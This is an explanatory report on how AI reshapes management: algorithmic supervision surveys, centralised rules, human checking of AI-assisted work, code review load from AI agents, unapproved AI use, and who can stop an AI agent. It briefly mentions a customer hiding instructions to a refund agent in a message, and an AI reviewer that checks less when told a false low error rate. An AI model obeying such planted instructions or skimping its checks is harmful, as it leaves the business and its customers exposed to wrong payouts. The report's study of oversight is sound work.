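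The closest evidence comes from factories. Eva Labro, Mark Lang and Jim Omartian studied more than 25,000 American manufacturing plants and found that those that used predictive analytics more left fewer decisions to local managers. Headquarters also had more control over data collection, and the plants spent less on managers' pay. The Kenan Institute's *Increased Use of Predictive Analytics Is Re-Shaping the Factory Floor* reports that the plants also became more efficient. The smaller role for local managers fits the earlier finding that firms with data networks gave plant managers less autonomy. However, analytics may not have caused the difference, because a headquarters that already wants tighter control has more reason to buy it. The result also may not apply to AI that summarises what people are doing, which is harder than forecasting a machine's output.

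### Software that supervises workers

The simplest algorithmic management follows fixed rules. Eurofound, the EU agency that researches working conditions, gives the example of software that offers a job to any worker within a mile of the client. Other software records how long the job took, where the worker went or what she said to the customer. It may then score these records, compare the score with a target, and recommend a bonus or a warning. People set the one-mile limit and the target, but the worker may not know either of them. More advanced systems find their own patterns in past data, so even their developers may struggle to explain a particular result.

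*Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) reviews research on how employers use algorithms to direct, evaluate and discipline workers. Employers direct workers by recommending some actions and restricting others, evaluate them by recording and rating what they do, and discipline them by replacing or rewarding them. Assembly lines and rule books did some of this too, but an assembly line sets the pace of work without evaluating how a worker speaks to a customer, and a rule book depends on a supervisor to notice when somebody breaks it. Software can record far more of the work and respond immediately.

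Some of these systems withhold information, which leaves workers with less to decide. Uber, for example, did not show drivers a passenger's destination until they had accepted the ride, so they could not judge whether the ride was worth taking. At one hospital, software limited when pharmacy assistants could ask a robot to load stock. The limits helped patients waiting for prescriptions but made the assistants' work more intense.

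Recommendations can be useful even when no worker would have thought of them. Crisis Text Line, a charity whose volunteers counsel people by text message, found that the word "ibuprofen" was 16 times as likely as "suicide" to predict that somebody needed emergency help. It moved messages containing the word up the queue, which helped cut the response time for high-risk texters from 120 seconds to 39. This gave volunteers less say over whom to answer first, though few would have wanted the old system back.

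#### How common it is

Many of the cases in the review come from online platforms, whose workers are mostly contractors. For ordinary companies, the best figures come from a survey by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) reports the results of telephone interviews with 6,047 mid-level managers in six countries, all at firms with at least 20 employees. The interviews took place between June and August 2024 and covered 15 uses of software, from setting work schedules to punishing poor performance.

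The table shows the percentage of managers whose firms used each kind of tool. The European figures are averages for France, Germany, Italy and Spain.

| Tool | United States | Europe | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the 15 | 90% | 79% | 40% |
| Instructing workers | About 90% | 69% | 25% |
| Monitoring workers | About 90% | 67% | 32% |
| Evaluating workers | About 90% | 35% | 11% |
| Monitoring conversations and messages | 55% | 6% | 8% |

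The last row comes from TUAC, the trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD, which responded to the survey in *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025). American firms also use more of these tools at once. In the OECD's *AI and work*, about three-quarters of American managers said their firms had ten or more of the 15 tools, while European firms most often had three to five.

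The survey behind these figures counted any software that automates part of a manager's job, including software that only collects data. A firm that records working hours electronically would count, so the figures do not mean that AI supervises workers at nine out of ten American firms.

#### Who gains authority

According to the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, 60% of managers thought the tools had improved their decisions. They said they had more information, decided faster and had more autonomy. If they are right, some decisions may have ended up with middle managers instead of moving to the top. A warehouse manager who can see every worker's output may no longer need to ask her own boss before changing a shift, while her staff lose the freedom to arrange the work among themselves.

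But managers may feel more autonomous because they can answer questions sooner, even if head office chose the targets and wrote the software's rules. Among managers whose firms used the tools, 28% reported that it was unclear who was accountable when a decision was wrong, 27% that they could not follow the software's logic, and 27% that the tools did not adequately protect workers' health. A manager who cannot follow a recommendation probably has little real authority over it, though the managers who reported this may not be the ones who reported more autonomy.

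The survey did not cover workers' own discretion. Hilde Nagell asked workers in Norway about theirs, in a study summarised in a report by FEPS, a think tank linked to Europe's social democratic parties. Workers under algorithmic management reported less autonomy, more work and more stress. They reported fewer of these problems where employees had a say in how the workplace ran. The management software may not have caused all of the difference, because companies may prefer to install it in jobs that already offered little freedom.

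The Norwegian result is still a reason to doubt that the technology alone determines how much freedom workers have. An employer can ask staff which targets make sense before it installs the software. In the OECD survey, 63% of firms said they consulted workers, but TUAC points out that they mostly consulted managers. Some countries also have laws that limit what employers may automate.

### Rules that settle cases in advance

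A company that gives all its branches the same AI system has to decide how the system should behave by writing instructions, setting thresholds such as the lowest acceptable credit score, and granting permissions such as the power to issue refunds. Suppose 400 shop managers each settle 50 late returns a week, some more generously than others. If the company hands late returns to an AI agent, it can decide how all 20,000 weekly cases are settled with one sentence in the agent's instructions, without overruling any shop manager.

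This moves decisions to the centre of the company, but not necessarily to the top. The chief executive may never see the sentence about late returns. A software engineer or a middle manager in customer service might have written it, and these people formally rank below many of those whose decisions they now make.

AI can even move decisions out of the company, to a software supplier. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Manager in the Machine* (2026) describes a Stanford study of four million job applications that 156 employers had screened with one supplier's algorithm. The researchers found clear racial disparities that the supplier's own audits had missed because the audits combined the results from all employers. If an algorithm favours one group at half of the employers and another group at the rest, the combined results can look fair even though neither half is. An applicant whom the algorithm scores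 badly may also be rejected by one employer after another.

Lending went through a similar change well before generative AI. Loan officers at local banks used to judge each borrower, but credit scores and automated rules replaced much of that judgement. Amar Bhidé, whom The Business of Government quotes, called statistical models and algorithms "a new form of centralized control" and linked their overuse to the financial crisis. If 100 loan officers each misjudge their local housing market, some will be too optimistic and others too cautious, but a single model that underestimates the chance of falling house prices makes the same mistake in every town. A central rule can therefore be more accurate than local judgement on average and still do more damage when it fails. The crisis had many other causes, so it is a weak test of Bhidé's view.

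Central rules can also incorporate the knowledge of the people they replace. Kellogg and colleagues describe a retail technology company that used to rely on fashion buyers to choose what to stock. The company began analysing how well the buyers' past choices had sold, and used the results to recommend more profitable stock. The buyers' experience had been a reason to let them decide, and the analysis now captured some of that experience.

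#### Managers who overruled a hiring test

Whether a company loses anything by taking decisions away from local managers depends on how good those decisions were. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied this at 15 companies hiring for low-skilled service work, similar to data entry or answering calls. The companies introduced an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Hiring managers saw the ratings but could still choose whomever they liked.

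Half the people in these jobs stayed no more than 99 days, even though the first weeks were paid training. The test was meant to reduce this turnover, and it seems to have worked. The companies introduced it at different times in different places, so the researchers could compare locations that had it with locations that did not yet. Workers hired with the test stayed about 25% longer.

The researchers then looked at 445 managers who had made about 91,000 hires with the test. They counted an exception whenever a manager hired an applicant with a worse rating over one with a better rating. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made, but some made far more than others. The managers who made the most exceptions hired people who left sooner, the opposite of what we would expect if they had overruled the test because they noticed something it had missed. The researchers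 estimate that workers would stay about 15% longer at a company whose managers all ranked near the bottom for exceptions than at one whose managers all ranked near the top.

A manager might make many exceptions because her green applicants were unusually weak. To check this, the study compared applicants who were passed over but hired in a later month with the applicants chosen ahead of them. Greens who had lost out to a red applicant stayed about 14% longer than the red one. Greens who had lost out to a yellow stayed about 4% longer, but that difference could easily be chance. Managers also did not seem to be choosing people who would leave sooner but work faster. At the six companies that recorded output, workers hired by managers who made many exceptions were no more productive.

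The main weakness is that the data record who started work but not who received an offer. A manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined an offer would appear to have overruled the test. The result held in cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where managers were less likely to run out of green applicants.

This is good evidence that some local discretion is worth little, at least when the job is simple and the company mainly wants people to stay. It gives head office a reason to limit the discretion of managers who overrule the test most, and a way to identify them. It is weaker evidence for taking the decision away from all managers, because those who made few exceptions may have made useful ones. Hoffman and colleagues also warn that managers' judgement may be worth more in skilled jobs, and that limiting it could demoralise them. Managers in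 the study generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

### Why a company might choose a less accurate AI

A company may do better to let an employee decide even if an AI makes better decisions, according to a 2020 model by Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans. In the model, the AI's choices are closer to what the company wants, while the employee may have other preferences. But the employee can discover things the AI does not know if she makes the effort, and the company cannot simply order her to do so. She has less reason to try if the AI will decide anyway, so the company may let her decide to encourage that effort, and accept some choices it dislikes.

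A very good AI can cause the same problem even when the employee has the final say, because she can just accept its answer. The Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) compares this to falling asleep at the wheel. Athey told the school that organisations "need to change the way they motivate people" when AI does part of their jobs.

A less accurate AI can help, as a simple example shows. Suppose an employee gains 1 from a correct decision and loses 0.15 by investigating a case. If she investigates, she finds the right answer 80% of the time, and otherwise she follows the AI.

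- **The AI is right 90% of the time.** Investigating would raise the chance of a correct decision from 90% to 98%. That is worth only 0.08 to her, so she doesn't investigate, and the company gets 90% of decisions right.
- **The AI is right 75% of the time.** Investigating raises the chance from 75% to 95%. That is worth 0.20 to her, so she investigates, and the company gets 95% right.

The company does better with the less accurate AI. It would do better still with the more accurate one if it could pay the employee to keep investigating, but it may be unable to tell whether she has investigated or just agreed with the software.

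The advantage of a weaker AI disappears if the better one is accurate enough. In this example, the employee stops investigating once the AI is right more than about 81% of the time. At that point she and the AI together get about 96% of decisions right, so an AI that exceeds 96% alone is worth having even if she never checks it. The case for a weaker AI therefore applies only when the better one's accuracy falls between these two figures, and AI has been improving quickly. Few companies would also want to tell customers that they deliberately bought a worse system. They might get the same benefit by hiding the AI's answer until the employee has written down her own.

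Athey and her co-authors also find that a company may prefer a biased AI if it wants employees to make an effort. If the AI is biased against the option an employee prefers, she has a reason to look for evidence supporting that option. For example, a regional manager who wants to open new shops might research a site more carefully if the software tended to reject new sites.

The model gives companies a reason to leave decisions with their staff even when AI could make them, but that reason depends on people having time to investigate. Gans (2017), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, had earlier considered a person overseeing a machine, whose judgement gets worse as the number of different situations they oversee grows. Beyond some point the machine has real authority, even if the person keeps the formal right to overrule it. A company that flattens its hierarchy by giving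 each manager more to oversee could reach that point unintentionally.

### How workers keep some control

Head office still depends on other people to carry out the rules it writes. Kellogg and colleagues describe a telecommunications company that gave its salespeople software to recommend which customers to approach. The salespeople worked on commission, could not see the reasons behind the recommendations, and often disagreed with them. So they pretended to follow the software while still choosing customers themselves, and for a time they had real authority over the choice, whatever the company's policy was.

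The company eventually fired many of them. Workarounds like this one can preserve local authority only while managers do not notice or do not mind, because workers have no right to them. The review does not show whether the salespeople were right about their customers. The hiring study is a reason not to assume they were, because those managers also believed they knew better than the test. But the salespeople lost money if they chose badly, while the hiring managers did not have to work with the people they chose.

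Workers can also influence a decision through the information they give the software. If head office sets a 30-day limit on returns, a salesperson who wants to help a loyal customer can enter a return made after 31 days as one made after 30. She then decides the case herself, which she can do because she, unlike anyone at head office, has met the customer.

Better software makes such tricks harder. Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers, wanted to stop the two sides from arranging work outside its system, so it used software that looked for words such as "Skype" and "phone" in their messages and reminded them of the rules. A retailer could similarly check the date of each return against the original receipt. The more of its work a company records, the fewer decisions its staff can make without head office seeing them. If an AI agent handled returns from start to finish, salespeople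 would also no longer have the chance to enter the wrong date.

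## How much AI-assisted work managers can check

A company can record everything its staff and AI agents do, even if no one has time to review the records. AI lets each employee produce more, and a flatter company has fewer managers to check the results, so the share of work that managers check can fall.

Suppose a manager has eight reports who each write ten customer quotes a week. Each quote takes 15 minutes to check, so she can check all 80 in 20 hours. The company then adopts AI, which doubles each person's output. It also removes another manager and moves that manager's eight reports to her, so she now has 16. This is more than the average of 12 that Lichtenberg gives for American managers, but far fewer than the 50 in Meta's engineering unit. Her reports now write 320 quotes a week, which would take 80 hours to check. If she still has 20 hours, she can check a quarter of them.

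If 4% of quotes contain a fault, the team used to produce about three faulty quotes a week, and she checked them all. It now produces about 13, and nine or ten reach customers unchecked. AI and the wider span contribute equally to the increase, since either one alone would have doubled the checking to 40 hours.

### Changing the assumptions

Each of the last three rows changes one assumption.

| Situation | Quotes checked | Faulty quotes per week | Faulty quotes nobody checks |
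|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI, 8 reports | 80 of 80 | 3.2 | 0 |
| With AI, 16 reports | 80 of 320 | 12.8 | 9.6 |
| Error rate falls to 2% | 80 of 320 | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| A check takes 7.5 minutes | 160 of 320 | 12.8 | 6.4 |
| She checks the riskiest quarter, which contains 75% of the faults | 80 of 320 | 12.8 | 3.2 |

Focusing the checks on risky quotes helps most here, but only because the example assumes she can tell which ones are risky. If her guesses are no better than chance, 9.6 faulty quotes still go out unchecked.

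AI would have to make far fewer errors to make up for the missing checks. Suppose the manager catches 80% of the faults in the quotes she checks. Before AI, she would have missed about 0.6 faults a week. To let through no more than that with AI, the error rate would have to fall from 4% to 0.25%.

A lower error rate may also lead her to check less. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who weighs the time spent checking against the time lost to faults that get through. In the paper's example, finding a fault takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and missing it wastes ten hours. The best checking time is then 7.8 minutes per item at an error rate of 4% and 4.3 minutes at 2%. For 320 quotes a week, the better AI therefore cuts checking from 41 hours to 23, but 2.7 faults get through in both cases.

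The worker in this model should stop checking if the error rate is below about 0.85%. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, she would first need to check 352 items without finding a fault, which would take more than four weeks at 80 items a week.

Lijo's assumptions also imply she should skim every quote instead of checking a quarter of them thoroughly. In twenty hours, she can spend 3.75 minutes on each quote and find about 53% of the faults, or nearly seven a week. If she spent 15 minutes on every fourth quote, she would find three. But this assumes she is as likely to spot a fault in the first minute as in any other. If she needs ten minutes to understand a quote, she will find almost nothing by skimming.

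### How well people check AI's work

People often accept wrong answers from AI even when free to reject them. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave gave 359 people seven puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. Some could consult a chatbot that was set to give the wrong answer on randomly chosen puzzles. People who consulted it followed its wrong advice about 80% of the time. People without AI solved 46% of the puzzles, while those with access to the chatbot solved 71% when it was set to be right and 32% when it was set to be wrong. Those with access were also more confident in their answers than those without.

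These puzzles are designed to trick people, so 80% is not an estimate for ordinary work. But professionals also miss errors in their own field. In a 2025 simulation, 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. They sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and three-quarters of the doctors had considered the drafts safe, Epocrates reports. All but one doctor sent at least one reply containing an error, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

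Time pressure makes people worse at checking AI's work, though perhaps not because they trust it more. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, a 30-second limit cut accuracy with AI from 52% to 39%. It cut accuracy without AI by about as much, and people who consulted the chatbot were no more likely to follow its wrong advice under the limit.

The closest parallel to a manager whose span has doubled is a non-AI example from patent offices. When a promotion leaves patent examiners with fewer hours per application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites this as evidence that reviewers become more lenient when they have less time for each item.

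In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, participants checked less when little was at stake or when they were short of time, so people who skip checks are not always careless. A manager with 20 hours to do 80 hours of checking would have to make similar choices.

Experts are less likely than novices to be misled by AI errors, but they are still misled too often to be a reliable check. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. A wrong suggestion cut the accuracy of inexperienced readers from 80% to 20%, and that of very experienced readers from 82% to 46%.

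People trained in AI can still be misled by its mistakes. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial of 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received flawed suggestions from ChatGPT reasoned significantly worse than those who received sound ones. Because all the doctors had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether the course helped.

Pay and feedback helped more in Shaw and Nave's third experiment. People who earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right, rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for other participants. A manager would struggle to get feedback that quickly, because she may not hear about a faulty quote for months, if ever.

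Careful review can still remove most errors. In clinical notes produced by speech recognition, human review cut significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, according to *For the record*. In a separate simulation, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI draft. Omissions may be particularly hard to catch, because the reviewer has to notice what is missing.

### Where output has outgrown review

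Programmers usually submit a change to a program as a "pull request", which somebody else reviews before merging. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) reports that AI agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month on GitHub by June 2026. It also cites data from Faros AI, which sells software analytics, on 22,000 developers. Between each organisation's periods of lowest and highest AI use, the median time in review rose by 441.5%, and the number of changes merged without review rose by 31.3%.

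*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites 2025 data from Faros on teams that used AI heavily. These teams merged 98% more changes, and the average change was 154% larger, so there was about five times as much code to review. Bugs rose by only 9%, so either each change was less faulty or many bugs had not yet been found.

Agent-written code is not always worse than human code. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that developers later undid changes by OpenAI's Codex about half as often as changes by people. But some problems build up slowly. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) studied 807 projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor and found a temporary gain in speed and a lasting rise in code complexity.

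It is also unclear whether programmers are reviewing a smaller share of AI's work. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that over half of the agent-written changes merged in public projects in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written changes. However, for 40% of agent-written changes, the only reviewer was the developer who had set the agent to work. Agent code gets more independent review than human code if that developer counts as independent, and less if not. Treude and Baltes add that developers can now review code while talking to the agent, which leaves no trace in the usual records, so Faros may have counted some reviewed changes as unreviewed.

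The best evidence on who bears the extra work comes from *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025). The study compared Microsoft's open-source projects in programming languages that Copilot supported with those in other languages, after Copilot's first preview in 2021. Less active contributors produced more code, while core developers reviewed 6.5% more and made 19% fewer changes of their own.

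Hoffmann and colleagues found that leading developers with free access to Copilot moved from project management to coding, which seems to contradict the earlier result. The two results could both be right if AI saves a senior person's time when she uses it herself but takes up her time when her juniors use it. In the example, the manager's juniors are the ones using AI.

AI can also give reviewers unnecessary work. At a New York health system, it drafted a reply to every patient message, although 80% of the messages never received one, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). Staff used only about a fifth of the drafts.

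### Remedies for scarce reviewing time

Companies and programmers have proposed many remedies, but hardly anyone has tested them. Treude and Baltes examined 50 documents about changes to code review and found no measurements of whether the proposed changes improved it. The evidence for each remedy is therefore mostly indirect.

#### Sampling by risk

A manager can check the items most likely to be wrong or to cause serious harm. The AI's confidence can help her find the likely errors. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), AI was wrong on 76 of the 122 questions where its confidence was low. But people did not reliably correct its errors. Seeing the AI's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17 points when the AI was right, and by a statistically uncertain 5 points when it was wrong. A manager might do better to form her own view before she sees the AI's.

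The quality of these warnings may matter more than small differences in accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points, yet people had to review 39% of one system's work and 30% of the other's to reach the same reliability. Managers can use such warnings to choose what to check without adding a layer of management. They should also check some items at random, or they may never discover a type of fault that the risk ranking misses.

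#### Peer review

If the 16 employees shared the 80 hours of checking, each would spend five hours a week on it, or 12.5% of a 40-hour week. That is realistic, since *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) reports that developers at large organisations already spend 10% to 15% of their time reviewing code. However, colleagues may go easy on each other, and the work may gradually fall to a few experts, as it did in Microsoft's projects. If those experts can block other people's work, they have in effect become another layer of the hierarchy.

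#### Specialist reviewers

Checking the other 240 quotes would take 60 hours, or one and a half full-time reviewers. The company in the example removed only one manager, so adding these reviewers would leave it with more people checking work than before. In Xu and colleagues' model of AI in hierarchies, the number of workers per expert also falls at first, then rises as AI improves.

Specialists should be better at checking AI-assisted work. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small experiment with radiology residents, found that those with more training were far less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong, though the paper calls for larger studies to confirm this.

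This remedy most clearly recreates a layer of hierarchy, because workers pass their output up to reviewers who can send it back. If the company classes the reviewers as individual contributors, the share of its employees who are managers still falls, and the company looks flatter in the data than it is in practice.

#### Automated checks

Software tests or a second AI can check every item without adding a layer of people, but an AI reviewer can also rely too much on the AI it checks. Lijo had an AI reviewer check AI-written briefs, each containing nine figures from company filings. When told that the drafting AI's error rate was a tenth of its true value, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief than when given the true rate, and it missed an error in 22.5% of briefs instead of none.

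Developers may also be less likely to act on AI reviewers' comments. In 278,790 review conversations, developers changed the code more often after a person reviewed another person's work than after conversations involving AI agents, according to *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026). The AI's comments may have been less useful, or there may have been less to fix.

#### Limits on work without sign-off

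A company can also restrict what people and agents may do without approval. Treude and Baltes found that restrictions were the response projects had adopted most often. The Rust programming language project, for example, accepts AI-written changes only if they are noncritical and agreed in advance. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a survey of 86 AI agent systems in use, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

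If the manager had to approve every quote, each employee could produce only five a week to fit her 20 hours. That is half as many as before, which would defeat the purpose of adopting AI. If only the riskiest quarter needed her approval, she could check all of those, and her staff would gain the authority to send the rest themselves, which would be real decentralisation. This rule would recreate a layer of management only if the company appointed someone new to give the approvals.

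Naito argues that limits on volume work better than hiring reviewers when output keeps growing. If the amount of work to check grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers would keep up for only 2.6 years. But Naito has in mind institutions such as patent offices, which cannot control how much people submit, while a company can ask its staff to write fewer quotes.

### The case against relying on managers

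The example assumes that the manager used to check everything, but few managers did. At the software company that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, managers could review only a few of each worker's chats. Managers who often overruled a hiring test chose people who left sooner. If the manager in the example had spent only five hours a week on checks before AI, two or three faulty quotes would already have gone out unchecked each week. With the same five hours now, that number would still rise to about 12.

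Monperrus goes further and argues that AI agents should replace people in most code review. Studies at Microsoft found that human reviewers mostly improved style and shared knowledge, and seldom caught deep errors. Monperrus expects that when AI writes the code, reviewers will approve whatever looks right and passes the tests. People would still approve high-risk changes, new designs and code that a named person must legally answer for. This is a convincing case against making a busy manager approve every routine change. Monperrus offers no new data, however, and the case is weaker outside programming, because a reply to a patient can't be tested the way software can.

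AI's work can also be easier to audit than a person's. An agent can keep a record of every instruction it received and every file it used, while an employee who writes a quote by hand may leave no record of her reasoning. An auditor who finds one wrong discount could search the records for every other quote with the same mistake, which might make up for many missed checks. But the records can be long, and somebody has to read them or know what to search for. Treude and Baltes found no test of whether such records help reviewers find faults in code, and they plan to run one themselves.

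## Who approves, monitors and can stop AI use in a company

If an auditor finds the same wrong discount in forty quotes written by an AI agent, the auditor needs to know who can switch the agent off. The answer depends partly on how the agent came into use at the company, because head office cannot stop a tool it does not know about.

### How AI enters a company

In the winter of 2025–26 the US Census Bureau asked firms whether the business used AI and whether its workers did. According to Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function, such as marketing or IT, while workers used it for their own tasks in 23%. According to a breakdown by the AI company TinyFish, both kinds of use occurred in 14.4% of firms, only workers used AI in 6.8%, and only the business did in 2.5%. So in about a third of the firms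 where workers used AI, the business did not report using it. The 2.5% may be firms where AI runs in the background and no employee works with it directly.

The 6.8% does not measure secret use, because one person answered both questions for each firm and so knew what the workers were doing. The questions also covered different periods, two weeks for the business and six months for the workers. If a respondent knew nothing about workers' AI use, the firm would have appeared to have none. About 117,000 firms answered, but Bonney and colleagues put the response rate at around 10%.

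Older figures made the gap between firms' and workers' AI use look much larger. Surveys found that 35% to 40% of American workers used AI when the Census Bureau was reporting that 5% to 7% of firms did. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes most of this gap to wording, because the bureau had asked only about AI used to produce goods or services. When it began asking in November 2025 about AI used in any business function, the share of firms rose from about 10% to 17%. The shares of firms and workers also differ because each firm counts once, however many people it employs. If one company has 910 employees and nine others have ten each, and only the large one adopts AI, 10% of firms have adopted it but 91% of workers could be using it with full approval.

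There is better evidence from Denmark on how the two routes combine. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations, including accountants, teachers and software developers, in late 2024. Where employers did not encourage chatbots, supply one or offer training, 41% of workers had used one at work, but only 7% did so daily. Where employers did all three, 93% had used one and 28% did so daily. Workers evidently start on their own, and employers have more influence over whether AI use becomes routine. Characteristics such as a firm's age, size and productivity explained almost none of the difference in whether employers encouraged chatbots, so the views of whoever was in charge could explain much of it.

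Managers seem to influence whether employees use AI. In *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, Makridis (2026) found that in a panel of more than 30,000 American employees, those who thought their organisation had a clear AI strategy were 27 percentage points more likely to use AI several times a week. Employees who received useful feedback at work were also more likely to see a clear strategy. Makridis concludes that people learn the strategy more from how their managers behave than from formal policy. These are correlations, and keen users may pay more attention to the strategy. But in *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) also found that adoption in Europe and the United States is closely linked to how firms manage people and whether they encourage AI. A company that cuts managers may therefore lose the people who show its staff what is allowed.

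Senior people also use AI more. By early 2026, just over 40% of senior leaders in Makridis's data used it frequently, compared with just over 20% of employees who managed nobody. Their jobs differ, which could explain some of the gap. In *Positional Technology*, Keum and Wang (2026) compared people of different ranks in the same firm, year and occupation, using anonymous reviews from Glassdoor, a website where employees rate their employers. Senior employees mentioned AI more often and more favourably than junior employees did. They linked it with business strategy and productivity, while junior employees linked it with their own skills and careers.

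In the reviews, people with the power to approve AI tend to like it more than those who would notice its faults first, which is awkward for oversight. This evidence is limited, because reviews show only what people choose to write about and job titles are a rough guide to rank. Keum and Wang cite a survey in which 76% of executives believed their employees were enthusiastic about AI, but only 31% of employees were.

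### Use without permission

Unapproved AI use, often called shadow AI, is employees' use of AI tools at work without their employer's permission or knowledge. Estimates vary widely because surveys count different things. According to an often repeated figure from an MIT report (quoted in Fortune, 2026), employees at more than 90% of companies used personal chatbot accounts for work, but a company counts even if only one employee did so. The report also drew on interviews at only 52 organisations and a survey of 153 senior leaders at conferences, as Makridis notes when discussing another of its figures.

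Companies that sell security or IT products have produced many of the other numbers. BlackFog, which sells software to prevent data leaks, found that 49% of 2,000 British and American employees used AI tools their employer had not approved (Williams, 2026, *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed*). A survey for the computer maker Lenovo found that between a fifth and a third of workers used AI outside the IT department's control (Help Net Security, *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training*). In a large survey by the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG, nearly half of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke company policy, TechInformed reports. Breaking policy is different from using unapproved tools, because an employee can also break the rules by uploading a customer's records to an approved tool.

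*Low Barriers, High Stakes* (Arntz, Baum and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 survey of nearly 10,000 employees in Germany, designed to represent the whole workforce and carried out without employers' involvement. It found that 64% of employees used AI at least occasionally, but only about a third of these users had a main tool that their employer had introduced. Roughly two in five of all employees therefore relied mainly on AI they had found for themselves.

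Many of them probably had permission, or had never been refused it. Only 6% of the employers in the Danish survey prohibited chatbots, while 43% encouraged them and 21% allowed them. Most of the rest had presumably not decided, or had not told their staff. In a 2025 survey of 604 German companies by the trade association Bitkom, 8% said private AI tools were in widespread use, 17% knew of isolated cases and another 17% suspected such use, according to Euro Security's *Shadow AI increasingly popular among employees* (2025). Under a quarter had any rules on the matter. Companies can report only the use they have noticed, so the usage figures are probably too low. Nobody has yet measured how many employees use AI against an instruction they know about, but the surveys suggest that far more employers are undecided than prohibit it.

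In a survey reported by the Journal of Accountancy, 57% of employees who used unapproved AI tools said their direct manager knew. Such a manager has in effect approved the tool, which gives them real authority over its use without formal authority. If the company removes the manager's job, employees keep using the tool, but the company loses the person who knew about it.

When a company provides chatbot accounts, it can set the rules for using them and read the records, whereas employees with private accounts decide for themselves how to use them. Arntz and colleagues found that workers whose employer supplied their main AI tool received more training and reported larger productivity gains, but software was also more likely to assign or monitor their work.

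### Three ways to handle one request

Suppose a retailer's sales team wants an AI agent that can read a customer's order history and pay refunds of up to $200 without human approval. The agent would pay 500 refunds a day, averaging $60. Suppose the company later tightens its returns policy, but the agent keeps applying the old one and gets 25 refunds a day wrong. The company then loses $1,500 each day the agent keeps running.

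#### A central committee

The company could send the request to a committee of lawyers, security specialists and senior managers. They know how someone might trick the agent into paying out, what data protection law allows, and whether another department has already bought something similar. But they probably don't know which customers abuse the returns policy, or that half of January's returns are unwanted presents without a receipt.

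An approval committee falls behind when requests arrive faster than it can decide them. If it meets every two weeks, receives 15 requests between meetings and settles ten at each, 65 will be waiting after six months, and a new request will wait about three months for a decision. In the meantime, a sales team may well start using a tool without approval, so a strict committee can increase unapproved use.

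The committee has clear authority to stop the agent, but it learns about the wrong refunds only if someone in sales reports them. If it then waits for its next meeting, the average delay of a week costs $10,500. The committee could avoid this delay by letting one person stop any system immediately and explain afterwards.

#### A central standard with a reviewer in each unit

Head office could instead write one set of requirements for all agents that spend money. Each agent might need a spending limit, a complete record of its actions and a named owner. A trained reviewer in the sales division would check the request against these requirements and refer it to head office only if it raised something new. She could approve the request within days because she knows the returns process and enough about AI to ask what the agent can access. If she can also switch the agent off, the company might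 lose only a day's worth of wrong refunds.

This arrangement fails when the reviewer depends on the people she reviews. If her boss is the sales director, whose bonus rises with customer satisfaction, she may hesitate to stop an agent that gives customers too much. Reviewers in different units may also interpret the same standard differently, and a standard written for chatbots may not cover what an agent can do. The company can protect the reviewer by letting her stop a system without the director's consent, while head office decides whether it may restart.

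Putting a half-time reviewer in each unit also costs more, since a company with 20 units needs the equivalent of ten full-time staff. It is still probably the best of the three arrangements for a request like this one, because the sales division has the knowledge needed to spot a bad refund and an unnecessary stop is easy to reverse. A committee is better suited to a system that could do lasting damage on its first day, such as one that moves the company's own money between banks.

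#### Approval by line managers

The sales team's manager could approve the agent the same afternoon. She knows the customers and hears their complaints, but she may not realise that a customer could hide instructions to the agent in a message, or that the agent's account can also access other people's records. She can tell her team to stop using the agent, but she may need the IT department to cut off its access to the payment system. If she discovers the policy error only in a monthly report, it could cost $45,000.

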